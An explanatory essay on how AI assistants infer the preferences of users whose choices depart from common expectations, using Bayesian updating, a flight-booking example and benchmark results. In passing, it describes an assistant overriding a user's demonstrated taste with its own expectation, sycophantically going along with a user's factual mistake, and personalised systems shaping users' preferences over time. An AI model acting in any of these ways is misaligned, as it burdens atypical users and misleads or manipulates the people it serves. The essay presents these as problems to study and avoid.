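# How an AI assistant should treat a user whose choices contradict common-sense expectations

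## A user who does not do what the model expects

Most AI assistants now run on a large language model, which learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and then learns to follow instructions. From that text, the model also learns what people usually want, such as lower prices, shorter journeys and letters laid out in the customary way. These expectations fit most users most of the time, but some users want something else, and many of them show it through what they do without saying so. Designers must then decide how much weight an assistant should give the general expectation against one user's behaviour.

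An AI assistant offers a traveller two flights. Both cost $400, leave at nine in the morning and make one stop, but one takes seven hours and the other eleven. The traveller picks the eleven-hour flight. A month later, the traveller leaves the assistant to book a trip somewhere else, and again a short flight and a long one cost the same. Which one should the assistant book?

The case is a simplified version of a flight-booking game that Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022) devised in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*. One person knows which flights the traveller likes, and another plays the assistant and has to infer those preferences from written messages. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) removed the messages in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In each of five rounds, their assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which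 one the user chose. A simulated user may prefer long flights, prefer short ones, or not care about duration.

The assistant's *prior* is what it expects a user to want before it has evidence about that user. A language model's prior comes mostly from text about people in general, in which a wish for longer flights is presumably rare. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) mentions a cruder expectation of the same sort, that everyone wants the cheapest option. A *demonstration* is behaviour that shows a preference without stating it, such as picking the eleven-hour flight rather than writing "I like long flights".

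The preference itself takes the form of a *reward function*, a formula that scores outcomes by how much the user wants them. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, use about the simplest formula that will do the job, a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × departure time + w₂ × duration + w₃ × stops + w₄ × price

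Each of the user's weights can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, the seven-hour flight has a duration of 0.4 and the eleven-hour flight 0.8. With a weight of −1 on duration, the flights score −0.4 and −0.8, and the traveller takes the short one. With a weight of 0.5, they score 0.2 and 0.4, and the traveller takes the long one. Departure time, stops and price add the same amount to both scores, so they do not affect the choice. The equal price matters because, if the long flight were $150 cheaper, an ordinary preference for low prices could explain choosing it.

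An *atypical user* is one whose preferences lie far from the assistant's prior. The term implies no fault, and it depends on the assistant's expectations as well as the user's preferences. A traveller who prefers longer routes would not be atypical if the prior came from people who collect airline miles, some of whom choose longer routes too. In the main experiments of Qiu and colleagues, the ideal assistant starts with all 624 possible users equally likely, so no user is atypical for it. An assistant whose expectations come from ordinary text starts with some users more likely than others.

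### Deferring, asking and overriding

At the second booking, the assistant can *defer* to the preference the user has shown, even though it conflicts with the assistant's prior expectation, and book the long flight. It can *override* that preference, acting on its own expectation, and book the short one. Or it can ask whether the user would like the longer flight again.

Deferring goes wrong when the earlier choice did not mean what it seemed to mean. Perhaps the traveller tapped the wrong line, or wanted a long stopover that one time to see a friend. The mistake then adds four hours to this trip and to each later one until somebody notices. An assistant can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. In *Building Personal Intelligence*, a Google account of how its Gemini assistant uses personal data, Venkatachary (2026) describes a user who likes coffee shops, asks for a trip to Australia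 and gets an itinerary of coffee shops. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) distinguishes between ignoring a past preference in a new task, letting it support the task, and letting it dominate. A taste for long flights might reasonably break a tie between two bookings without making every weekend trip a long-haul one.

When an assistant wrongly overrides a traveller's demonstrated preference for long flights and books a short one, the traveller has to notice, cancel and book again. Each instance may be minor, but the extra work falls every time on the same people, those who don't match the prior. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) points out a similar problem with writing assistants, whose one-size-fits-all output leaves some people with extra editing to turn generic text into what they wanted. A further harm is not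 directly visible, because when a traveller gives up and flies the short route, the resulting record looks like confirmation of the prior.

A needless question does less harm than either error, but it still does some. In Lin and colleagues' game, both players lose points when the assistant picks the wrong flight and earn points when it picks the right one, with more to earn for each round in which it doesn't ask for help. Real bookings seem similar. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) treats the relation between user and assistant as a principal-agent problem, in which one party decides on another's behalf with imperfect information and possibly different aims. People delegate partly to avoid making the decision themselves, but they still have to make it if the assistant checks every detail with them.

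### Where demonstrations come from

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, describe personalisation as a process by which an AI system adapts its behaviour to the information it has, or can infer, about an individual user. This information was not in the model's training data, so the model has to receive it during use. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit preferences, which the user states and the assistant can apply directly, from implicit ones, which the assistant has to infer from behaviour or context. Demonstrations are evidence of implicit preferences.

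Many kinds of behaviour can be evidence of what a person wants. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) list examples for robots: comparing two options, demonstrating a task, pushing the robot's arm aside, switching the robot off, and even leaving shoes in a neat row by the door, since somebody took the trouble to line them up. They propose reading each as a choice from a set of options, made more or less in accordance with the person's reward function. Somebody who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, and so has shown a preference for it to stop. An edit to an email can be read the same way, since the user could have left the draft alone.

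As Jeon and colleagues acknowledge, the weak point is that the set of options is often implicit, and the system may get it wrong. If the traveller didn't see the seven-hour flight because it was below the edge of their phone screen, they had only one option, and choosing it is not evidence of their preference about flight duration.

A user's wording can also be evidence of their preferences. Lin and colleagues imagine a user who asks for "the JetBlue flight," which is also expensive. The choice of flight alone could mean that the user likes JetBlue, likes paying more, or both. But the user could have called it the expensive flight and didn't, which suggests that they cared about the airline.

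Writing samples are a richer source of information about a user. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz et al., 2025) presents PROSE, a method that turns such samples into a short description of the user's style. The model writes its own version of a text the user has already written, compares the two, revises its description of the user's preferences and tries again, for up to five rounds in the paper's experiments. It then breaks the description into parts and checks each part against other samples from the same user. In one example, a simulated user writes "&" in place of "and", and the method infers the preference "Use ampersands for conjunctions". An assistant relying only on general expectations might well have corrected those ampersands as errors. The check against other samples helps prevent the opposite mistake of treating a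 feature of one text as part of the user's style. For example, it discarded "Include personal details about characters", which reflected only one text.

A user's edits to an assistant's draft are weaker evidence of what the user wants than text the user writes from scratch, because they keep traces of the draft. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues illustrate this with a summary of an encyclopedia article on hot dogs. The assistant wrongly guesses that the user wants questions and answers. The user, who wants a text for young children, simplifies the words and makes the tone jollier but leaves the questions in. When the same user writes the summary from scratch, it contains no questions. A system that learned from the edited version could therefore mistake its own choice of format for the user's preference. Akbulut and colleagues report a broader concern from research on recommender systems, that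 personalised systems may shape people's preferences over time instead of adapting to them.

Commercial assistants gather demonstrations mainly through memory. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* distinguishes details that a user has explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember from information in past chats, where a remark about liking Thai food may influence a later answer about lunch. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) describes a newer system in which a background process assembles such information from many conversations. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes how Google's assistant can go beyond past chats and, with the user's permission, draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, and how users can correct it in passing ("Remember, I prefer window seats").

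More data of this kind gives the model more chances to misread the user. Woodward gives the example of a user who has hundreds of photographs from a golf course because they love a son who plays golf, not because they love the game. Venkatachary adds concert tickets bought as a present for a brother, and a book that the buyer returned the next day. In each case the user did what the data shows, but it would be wrong to infer a taste from it. The traveller's eleven-hour flight could be another such case, for example if a colleague had already booked a seat on it.

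### Taste, means and fact

When a user's choice contradicts the prior, there are three quite different things they may be at odds about, and people easily confuse them.

The conflict may be over taste. The traveller likes long flights because they are a chance to read without phone calls, and finds a long connection less nerve-racking than a short one. Most people would choose otherwise, but that doesn't make the traveller's preference a mistake for the assistant to correct.

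The user and the assistant may also seem to disagree about means. Suppose the traveller wants to arrive rested for a meeting the next morning, and then picks the eleven-hour flight. By that standard the choice looks poor, because the shorter flight leaves four more hours to sleep in a hotel. General knowledge counts for more here than in a matter of taste, since what tires most people probably tires this traveller too. But the traveller may sleep well on aeroplanes and badly in hotels, or may have a second aim that never came up, such as finishing the slides. Likewise, a programmer who asks for readable code and then shortens every variable name to one letter may be making a choice that doesn't serve the goal, or the assistant may have the goal slightly wrong.

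The user may also be mistaken about a fact. Suppose the traveller chooses the eleven-hour flight because they wrongly believe that the seven-hour one lands at an airport two hours out of town. That choice shows no liking for long flights, and an assistant that booked them from then on would be acting on a misunderstanding. Going along with the false belief would be *sycophancy*, agreeing with or pleasing the user at the expense of accuracy or of the user's interests. The assistant should correct the mistake and let the user choose again, rather than override the choice with its own. If the traveller still takes the eleven-hour flight, the airport was not the only reason, and the assistant has better evidence of a real preference than it had before.

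The question of when to defer, ask or override arises mainly with taste and means, because a traveller's preferences don't change facts such as where the airport is. The user is the authority on taste. Authority over means is divided, which is why arguments about paternalism (interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good) apply there. In practice, this is hard to act on because the assistant receives the same click whether the user's choice concerns fact, taste or means.

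### Why have a prior at all

An assistant that gave up its general expectations to avoid wronging atypical users could not do much for anybody. At the traveller's first booking there is no behaviour to go on, so the best guess is one that suits most people. OpenAI illustrates this, perhaps unintentionally, with a request for help planning a few free days in Singapore. Without memory, the model proposes Marina Bay, Gardens by the Bay and meals at the hawker centres, the city's halls of food stalls. With memory, it builds the trip around wildlife photography, strong air conditioning and quiet dinners, and plays down the hawker centres because this user dislikes cramped seating. OpenAI presents the first itinerary as the inferior one, which it is for this user, but it is a sensible plan for someone the model knows nothing about.

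A prior is still useful after the model has seen some demonstrations, because a single choice is consistent with many reward functions. Someone who picks an expensive JetBlue flight might be loyal to the airline or might enjoy spending money. Even if the user hasn't explained the choice, general knowledge of people suggests that loyalty is more likely.

One surprising preference does not make a person unusual in every respect. The traveller chose the longer of two flights at the same price, which is no evidence about how much they care about price, so an assistant that defers to them on duration should still look for cheap fares. It also has no reason yet to drop its ordinary expectations about seats or departure times. Even on duration, it may still be reasonable after one such choice to expect that the traveller would usually prefer a shorter flight, but not after ten.

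## How much evidence it should take to overturn a general expectation

Somewhere between the first long flight and the tenth, the assistant should stop expecting this traveller to want short ones. Where exactly depends on how rare the preference is and on how reliably a single choice reveals it. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(preference | choices) ∝ P(choices | preference) × P(preference)

The last term is the prior. The term before it is the *likelihood*, how probable the observed choices would be if the user had a given preference. Multiplying the two for every candidate preference and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the *posterior*, the assistant's belief after combining the prior with the demonstrations. The rule also works one choice at a time. Tsvilodub and colleagues write it this way for the flight game, using the posterior after each round as the prior for the next.

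The likelihood requires some model of how people choose. If travellers always took the flight that scored highest for them, one long flight would rule out every preference for short ones, and one slip of the thumb would mislead the assistant for good. Most work on learning preferences therefore assumes a *noisily rational user*, who usually picks what they prefer but sometimes slips, more often when the options are close in value. If r(a) is the score that the user's reward function gives to option a, then

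P(user picks a) = exp(β × r(a)) / Σ exp(β × r(b)), summing over all the options b

The rationality parameter is β. When β is zero, the user picks at random, and as it grows, the user comes closer to always picking the best option. The odds of picking one option over another depend only on β times the difference in their scores.

In the scoring example, a traveller with a weight of 0.5 on duration scores the eleven-hour flight 0.4 and the seven-hour flight 0.2. With β at 11, that traveller picks the long flight 90% of the time, compared with 10% for a traveller with a weight of −0.5. If the flights had differed by only half an hour, the first traveller would have picked the longer one just 57% of the time, so the same choice would have been very weak evidence of a preference for longer flights.

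### The traveller's case in numbers

Suppose 5% of travellers like long flights. When fares are equal, they pick the long flight 90% of the time, and everybody else picks it 10% of the time. Out of 1,000 travellers, 45 of the 50 who like long flights pick one, and so do 95 of the 950 who don't. So of the 140 people who picked the long flight, 45 like long flights, which is 32%. One such choice raises the assistant's estimate from 5% to 32%, but the traveller still probably doesn't like long flights.

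The later steps are easier to calculate using odds. The prior odds are 1 to 19, and each choice of a long flight multiplies them by 9, the ratio of 90% to 10%. After two such choices the odds are 81 to 19, or 81%, and after three they are 729 to 19, or 97.5%. Choosing a short flight divides the odds by 9, which cancels one long flight, in either order.

The table repeats the calculation for a much rarer preference and for a noisier population, in which people who like long flights pick them 70% of the time and others pick them 30% of the time.

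| Long flights chosen in a row | Prior 5%, picks 90% / 10% | Prior 5%, picks 70% / 30% | Prior 0.1%, picks 90% / 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 11% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 81% | 22% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 40% | 42% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 61% | 87% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 78% | 98% |

The prior determines how much evidence is needed to overturn the expectation, and the noise in users' choices determines how much evidence each choice provides. If the preference is fifty times rarer, it becomes more likely than not after the fourth choice instead of the second. Making the users noisier causes the same delay.

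Two hypotheses are too few, though, because some travellers don't care about duration. Suppose 5% of travellers like long flights, 10% are indifferent and pick either one half the time, and 85% prefer short flights. After three long flights, the chance that the traveller prefers short ones has dropped below 2%, but there is a 25% chance that they are indifferent. That chance matters a good deal if the assistant would pay $50 more for a long flight, but hardly matters at equal fares, because an indifferent traveller loses nothing by taking the long one.

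### From a belief to a booking

This way of inferring preferences comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from behaviour. Earlier methods returned a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), argued that behaviour rarely contains enough information to identify one, and proposed a probability distribution over all the candidates. Their likelihood is the noisily rational formula, with a parameter for confidence in the person's ability to choose well. Because they deal with people who take many actions in a row, they score each action by the total reward it leads to if the person acts well afterwards. A flight choice is a single action, so its own score is enough.

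They also proved that an assistant uncertain about the user's reward function does best to average the candidate reward functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and act on the average. If the candidate weights on duration are 0.5 and −0.5, the assistant should book the long flight once the posterior probability that the traveller likes long flights passes 50%. It should therefore book the short flight after one long choice and the long flight after two. If people who dislike long flights dislike them twice as much as the others like them, the threshold rises to 67%. The assistant could also ask the traveller, though asking has its own drawback.

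The calculation for two flights can be done by hand. For a robot or a game it can take too much computation to be practical, because the program must work out the best behaviour under every reward function it considers. In *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, Brown and Niekum (2019) estimate that drawing a single sample from the posterior would take over ten hours of training on Atari games. They replaced the likelihood with one based on comparisons between whole demonstrations, and drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop. An assistant that watches people choose between finished options avoids the slower calculation from the start.

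### How reliable to assume the user is

We can't estimate β from a person's choices alone, because β and the scores only ever appear multiplied together, so a careful user with mild tastes and a careless user with strong ones can behave identically. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that estimating β requires a known reward function for calibration. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calibrated it by giving people known goals and recording how well they pursued them, with five responses to each of four goals. To do the same, a travel company would have to ask its customers to book flights for an imaginary person, and few would do that for long.

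Designers therefore have to guess how reliably people choose what they prefer, and guessing too high is worse than guessing too low. Suppose the assistant assumes that people pick their preferred flight 99% of the time when the truth is 90%. After the user chooses one long flight, the assistant's estimate that they prefer long flights rises from 5% to 84%, when it should rise only to 32%. Ghosal and colleagues proved that when a person makes a poor choice, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed reliability, β, rises. They recommend erring on the low side.

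That advice has a drawback that their argument leaves out. They show that a low β does little harm when the person chooses perfectly, but only under a uniform prior, where no preference starts with an advantage. With a 5% prior, a designer who cautiously assumes 70% when the truth is 90% makes the traveller demonstrate the preference four times instead of two. Only atypical users face this delay, since the others already get what they want.

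β doesn't have to be a single fixed value. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, put a prior on the noise parameter as well as the preferences and infer both together. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies β from choice to choice according to how reliable each choice is likely to be. A booking made after twenty minutes of comparing flights could then count for more than a tap on the first result.

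### Priors near zero

If an assistant gives a preference a prior probability of exactly zero, nothing the user does can raise it, because any likelihood times zero is zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised leaving a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, since otherwise astronauts returning with samples of the cheese could not persuade anyone who had ruled it out.

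Even a preference with a prior probability of one in a million would become more likely than not after seven long flights, if each choice were clean evidence. In practice, when a preference is that unlikely, ordinary explanations such as a shared account or a badly sorted list are far more probable, and more of the same choices may not help distinguish them from the preference.

Designers usually give a preference zero prior probability by leaving it out of the model. A designer who can't imagine anyone liking long flights might allow the weight on duration to be only −1, −0.5 or 0. After the traveller chooses twenty long flights, the posterior settles on 0, the nearest value on the list, and the assistant treats the traveller as someone who doesn't care about duration. The error is hard to spot because the assistant has visibly learned something from the choices.

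A language model's common sense can introduce the same fault. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) had a language model mark which features of a scene mattered to a robot's task, so that the robot would not treat the rest as meaningful. They penalised the robot's reward function for depending on unmarked features, which discouraged that dependence but still allowed it. Deleting those features would have discarded useful information whenever the language model was wrong. Their complete method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that also learned from language.

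### Choices that share a cause

Multiplying by 9 for every long flight assumes that the choices are independent once the preference is fixed. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, state explicitly that they assume the person doesn't consider earlier demonstrations when giving a new one. But travellers rebook what worked last time, and booking sites put it at the top of the list. If three long flights all went to the same conference with the same colleague on board, the second and third add almost no evidence, and the right figure is close to 32%, not 97.5%.

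One fix is to count each additional choice for less than the one before. *Belief or Circuitry* (2026), a study of how language models pick up hidden structure from examples, describes a belief's log-odds as a starting value plus evidence that grows in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of observations. With α at 0.5, nine choices count as three. For the traveller with the 0.1% prior, the preference would then become more likely than not at the tenth long flight instead of the fourth. Choosing α is difficult because it depends on why the choices resemble each other.

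People also change. Ramachandran and Amir assume that a person pursues a fixed reward and isn't experimenting, but a traveller on a first intercontinental trip may be experimenting. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models a person who chooses by their current estimate of what they like, which approaches the truth over time. Under this model, early choices deserve less weight than later ones, which the simple product doesn't account for.

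### Letting the population fade

Most preferences come in degrees, and for these the prior should give way gradually. Take the amount a traveller would pay to avoid an extra hour in the air. Suppose that across the population this amount follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and that each observation of one traveller gives a noisy reading of their own amount, with standard deviation σ. After n readings that average x̄, the posterior mean is

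estimate = (n × x̄ + k × μ) / (n + k), where k = σ² / τ²

The formula treats the population's average as k extra readings, where k is fixed, so the average makes up a smaller share of the estimate as the number of real readings, n, grows. Statisticians call this method *shrinkage* because it pulls each person's estimate towards the population's average.

Suppose the average traveller would pay $30 to avoid an hour of flying, individuals differ from that average by about $20, and each reading is off by about $40. Then k is 4. Our traveller's readings average −$10, meaning that they would pay $10 to have the extra hour. The assistant's estimate is $22 after one reading, $10 after four and zero after twelve. It doesn't believe that this person likes long flights until the thirteenth reading.

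Choices show only that one option beat another, so practical systems have to approximate when they update a normal prior. Some feedback suits a normal prior directly. Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, turned remarks such as "Good job" into numerical scores and used them to update a normal prior over several weights at once.

The value of k should differ between preferences. Where people vary widely, as they presumably do over window and aisle seats, τ is large and a few choices should be enough to overturn the general expectation. More choices should be needed where nearly everybody agrees. A *hierarchical* model uses other users' choices to estimate both what people want on average (μ) and how much they differ (τ).

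### Where the language model comes in

A company with no such data can use a language model in two ways. It can get the prior from the model and update it with a separate program. Or it can include the user's earlier choices in the model's context (the text the model receives before answering) and have it recommend something directly, in which case the model combines the prior and the evidence internally.

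*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) compared explicit updating with letting a language model make the predictions itself. In the explicit version, the model reads a description of the task and sometimes of the person, then estimates, for example, how many Swiss francs that person would pay to save an hour. A program converts these estimates into weights, puts a normal distribution around them and updates it with the noisily rational formula. On seven datasets of choices about transport, cars, beer and credit cards, this predicted a new user's choices 5 to 40 percentage points better than starting with no expectations. When the same model was given the same choices in its context and predicted the next ones itself, it was never significantly better than the explicit version, and was up to 18 points worse. The main model was the fairly small Qwen3-32B with its reasoning switched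 off, so the gap may be narrower for stronger models.

The prior helped, but a modest amount of data was more useful. On a measure that also penalises misplaced confidence, the prior was as informative as a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. On three datasets, its advantage in accuracy disappeared after a single observed choice. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tested six leading models of the time on other estimation problems and found their priors about as informative as five samples of data.

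Language models were much worse at stating how much people differ. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked them for a plausible range around each answer, the ranges had to be widened about 16-fold before the program learned from choices as quickly as it did with a fixed, broad prior. Because k depends on the square of τ, a spread 16 times too narrow gives the prior 256 times too much weight. In the example above, k would go from 4 to 1,024, and the traveller would need over 3,000 readings to convince the assistant, even if its estimate of the average person were accurate.

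Somebody can find that error in the explicit design because the range is a number in a file, but nobody sets k in the implicit design. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) has a hopeful title, but later tests are less encouraging. In *BayesBench* (2026), Samanta, Magesh and colleagues showed seven models the flips of a biased coin one at a time. The smaller models updated too little, and the larger ones often updated too much. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) recounts earlier experiments in which models' predictions failed a basic consistency condition, which is that a Bayesian's forecast should not drift, on average, as more data come in. The researchers concluded that language models are not Bayesian in general.

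Meaningful names can also make it harder for a model to overturn a wrong expectation. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, had models repeatedly recommend one of three kinds of clothing and receive a score after each attempt. In one condition, the item that general knowledge favoured scored worst. Qwen3-32B then lost 86% of what it would have lost by always recommending the worst item, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite lost 56%. A standard algorithm that uses only the scores lost 15%, and both models did about as well when the items had meaningless names. Part of the failure is in how models gather evidence rather than how they weigh it, since a model that gets a passable score from the item it expected to be best may never try the others.

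Even a correct recommendation from an implicit system doesn't show how firmly the system holds the belief behind it. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish the content of a belief, which is its current prediction, from its weight, which is the number of new observations that would count for as much. One head in two tosses and twenty in forty both suggest a fair coin, but the next toss should change the first belief much more. They gave nine models either 64 coin tosses or a summary of the same tosses, then added new ones. Depending on the model, the full record had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses and the summary had the weight of 9 to 151. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

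An explicit system can show its inferences to the user as well as the designer. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), people choose between two options, read in plain language what the preference model would infer from the choice, and confirm or edit it. Finding out what an implicit system has inferred takes much more work, because Tsvilodub and colleagues had to train probes, small models that decode another model's internal activity. However, an explicit system can't use information that its formula has no term for. If the traveller mentions that a sister lives near the connecting airport, a program with four weights can't use the remark, while a language model can recognize that it explains the long flights.

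Models can recover some of the missing weight without giving up that flexibility. When the models in Li and colleagues' experiments first worked out the counts and wrote them down, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67 in either form, though their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong. This is a reason for an assistant with a memory to store "chose the longer flight three times out of three, at equal fares" rather than "likes long flights", which could rest on one booking or on thirty.

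## What current models do with users who differ from the norm

Coin tosses test how a model weighs evidence when it has few expectations. Models have many expectations about people, and *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) measured how these affect their accuracy. The researchers expanded 1,000 short character sketches into simulated users, with details such as a job, a cultural background and a medical history, and had GPT-5 write preferences for each user. Some preferences fit a stereotype about that kind of person, some go against it, and others are neutral. To check the first two kinds, the researchers showed GPT-5 each preference alone, asked what sort of person would most likely hold it, and compared the answer with the simulated user.

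*SubtleMemory* (2026), a benchmark that draws on the same data, lists the preferences of one user, apparently of Nigerian background. The stereotypical ones include spicy jollof rice (a West African dish) and African literary classics. The anti-stereotypical ones include Nordic detective series, ambient music and quiet coffee shops. Science fiction and homemade pizza count as neutral. The anti-stereotypical label means only that these preferences differ from what GPT-5 would expect of such a user, since there is nothing strange about someone from Nigeria liking Nordic detective series.

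The simulated users rarely state their preferences. They ask the chatbot to polish an email or translate a message, and the text incidentally reveals something about them. Each exchange lasts two to six turns and is part of a chat history of up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). At the end, the user makes a request to which the preference is relevant. The model either writes its own answer or chooses from four reasonable ones, only one of which suits this user, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

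Jiang and colleagues tested six OpenAI models: o4-mini, two versions of GPT-4.1 (the full model and mini) and three of GPT-5 (Chat, mini and nano). On average, the models got 48.9% of stereotypical preferences right, 41.6% of neutral ones and 33.0% of anti-stereotypical ones. Cutting the history to 32,000 tokens by removing irrelevant conversations made no significant difference, which suggests that the models could find the hints but had trouble interpreting them.

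Stereotypes alone can't have supplied the right answers, because Jiang and colleagues discarded questions that a chatbot could answer without the history. More likely, stereotypes helped the models interpret hints in the history. A reader who already expects a user to like jollof rice will take a passing mention of it as a preference, but may dismiss a passing mention of a Norwegian detective as noise. For atypical users, the models have only the hints to go on. In *Know It, Act on It* (2026), GPT-4o-mini got 1.2% of anti-stereotypical preferences right without any memory of the user.

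The models scored lowest when users pasted in messages containing someone else's preferences. They handled only 17.5% of these cases correctly, compared with 42.1% when the preference was the user's own. The 17.5% figure varied widely, but it is lower than guessing would give on the multiple-choice questions, so the models may often have mistaken the other person's preferences for the user's. For example, a traveller who forwards a colleague's eleven-hour itinerary could end up with the colleague's flights.

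Jiang and colleagues improved the overall score of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, through reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model generates answers and training strengthens the ones that match the user's preference. After training on 18,000 questions about other simulated users, it scored 53.8% on the multiple-choice questions and 56.0% on the open ones, compared with 45.6% and 46.2% for GPT-5-Chat. A version that kept a short written memory of each user instead of the full history scored even higher, at 55.2% and 60.7%.

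It is unknown whether any of this helped the anti-stereotypical group, because Jiang and colleagues break accuracy down by type of preference for the OpenAI models but give only overall scores for the trained ones. The training reward is the same for every correct answer, so a model could increase its reward by improving on the preferences it already handled well.

### When the evidence is strong enough

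A model can score lower on atypical users even if it weighs evidence correctly. When the hints about a user's tastes are ambiguous, Bayes' rule keeps the estimate near the prior, so even an ideal assistant would misjudge rare tastes more often than common ones. To show that a model weighs evidence badly, a test has to include evidence strong enough to establish what the user prefers.

Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026), in *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, built one around investments. A simulated customer divides a budget between two assets with different prices, and only one of them pays out, with equal chances. Putting everything into the cheaper asset gives the highest return on average, while splitting the money protects against bad luck. The customer's choices follow from two numbers. One is ordinary risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra money loses its appeal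 (the function u below). The other, written here as d, is disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to the worse outcome:

value = [u(better outcome) + (1 + d) × u(worse outcome)] / (2 + d)

When d is 0, both outcomes get equal weight, as in the textbook theory; when it is 0.9, the worse outcome gets about 66% of the weight. The simulated customers never choose by mistake, so their choices are reliable evidence of their preferences. GPT-5, Gemini and Claude each received up to 125 of a customer's past choices and then recommended how to divide the budget at 25 new pairs of prices.

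Without any of a customer's past choices, GPT-5 recommended whatever maximised the average return. Given more of them, it adjusted for risk aversion, especially when that aversion was strong, but for most customers it learned little about disappointment aversion. After 125 choices from a customer whose disappointment aversion was 0.1, its recommendations implied a value of about zero. Claude recovered both risk aversion and disappointment aversion for most customers, while Gemini improved mainly for those with strong disappointment aversion. Three standard machine-learning methods improved in almost every case when given the same choices, so the choices contained information that GPT-5 didn't use.

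GPT-5's default was not the common-sense one either. As Kim and colleagues point out, most people are somewhat averse to disappointment, so a customer who is typical of people in general can still be atypical under a model prior that resembles an economics textbook.

Although GPT-5 gave too little weight to a record of 125 choices, it sometimes followed a single choice too closely. In those cases it copied the pattern so literally that it put nearly the whole budget into the more expensive asset across a wide range of prices. That is a bad bet whatever the customer's attitude to risk, because both assets are equally likely to pay.

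Newer models do well when the behaviour is explicit enough. *Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-v4-pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro on simulated housework. In each task, the model saw three unexplained demonstrations by the user, then got a vague instruction such as "prepare an apple" in a new room. It had to work out which of the user's habits applied, such as washing fruit before cutting it. Gemini saw the demonstrations as images from a video, and the other three models read them as written logs of actions.

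For habits about how to handle things and where to put them, GPT-5.5 identified the right preference 82% of the time without demonstrations and 92% of the time with three. Common sense was enough for most of these users. It helps little with habits about the order of tasks, where demonstrations raised GPT-5.5's accuracy from 19% to 78%. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-v4-pro performed about as well. Gemini, working from images, averaged 23% across both kinds of habit without demonstrations and 58% with them.

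Models that could name a user's preference did not always act on it. When GPT-5.5 planned straight from the demonstrations, its plans needed an average of 14 changes to match the user's way of doing the task. The average fell to 7.5 when the model first put the preference into words, and to 5 when Xu and colleagues told it the right preference. Writing an inference down before using it also helped with coin tosses. These seem to be the newest models tested in this way, so how later models treat atypical users is largely unknown.

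### Examples that contradict the meaning of words

In 2023, it was less clear that examples in a prompt could override what a model had learned in training. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) tested this with swapped labels. In one task, the prompt showed positive film reviews labelled "negative" and negative ones labelled "positive", then asked for the label of a new review. The paper scored answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the examples would score far below the 50% expected from guessing.

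With 16 examples of each label, large models did follow the swapped labels. Averaged over several such tasks, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answers. The original GPT-3, despite its size, dropped only to about the level of guessing, perhaps because the examples weakened its reliance on the usual rule without teaching it the new one.

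Training models to follow instructions made them rely more on the ordinary meanings of labels, even when the examples they were given swapped those labels. Google's PaLM models followed the swapped labels often enough that their accuracy, measured against the ordinary labels, fell as low as 31%. Their instruction-tuned versions never did worse than guessing. The tuned models could still learn from examples, and were better than the originals at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". The stronger reliance on ordinary meanings is a drawback for assistants, nearly all of which have had this kind of training.

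Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the experiment with eight open models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma families. The models had 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and were given at most eight examples. With correct labels, Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of one set of film reviews correctly. With swapped labels, its answers matched those labels 52.6% of the time, which is close to chance. Krishna Kumar also reports an "override rate" of exactly zero, but this figure is meaningless because it counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped one, which no answer can do.

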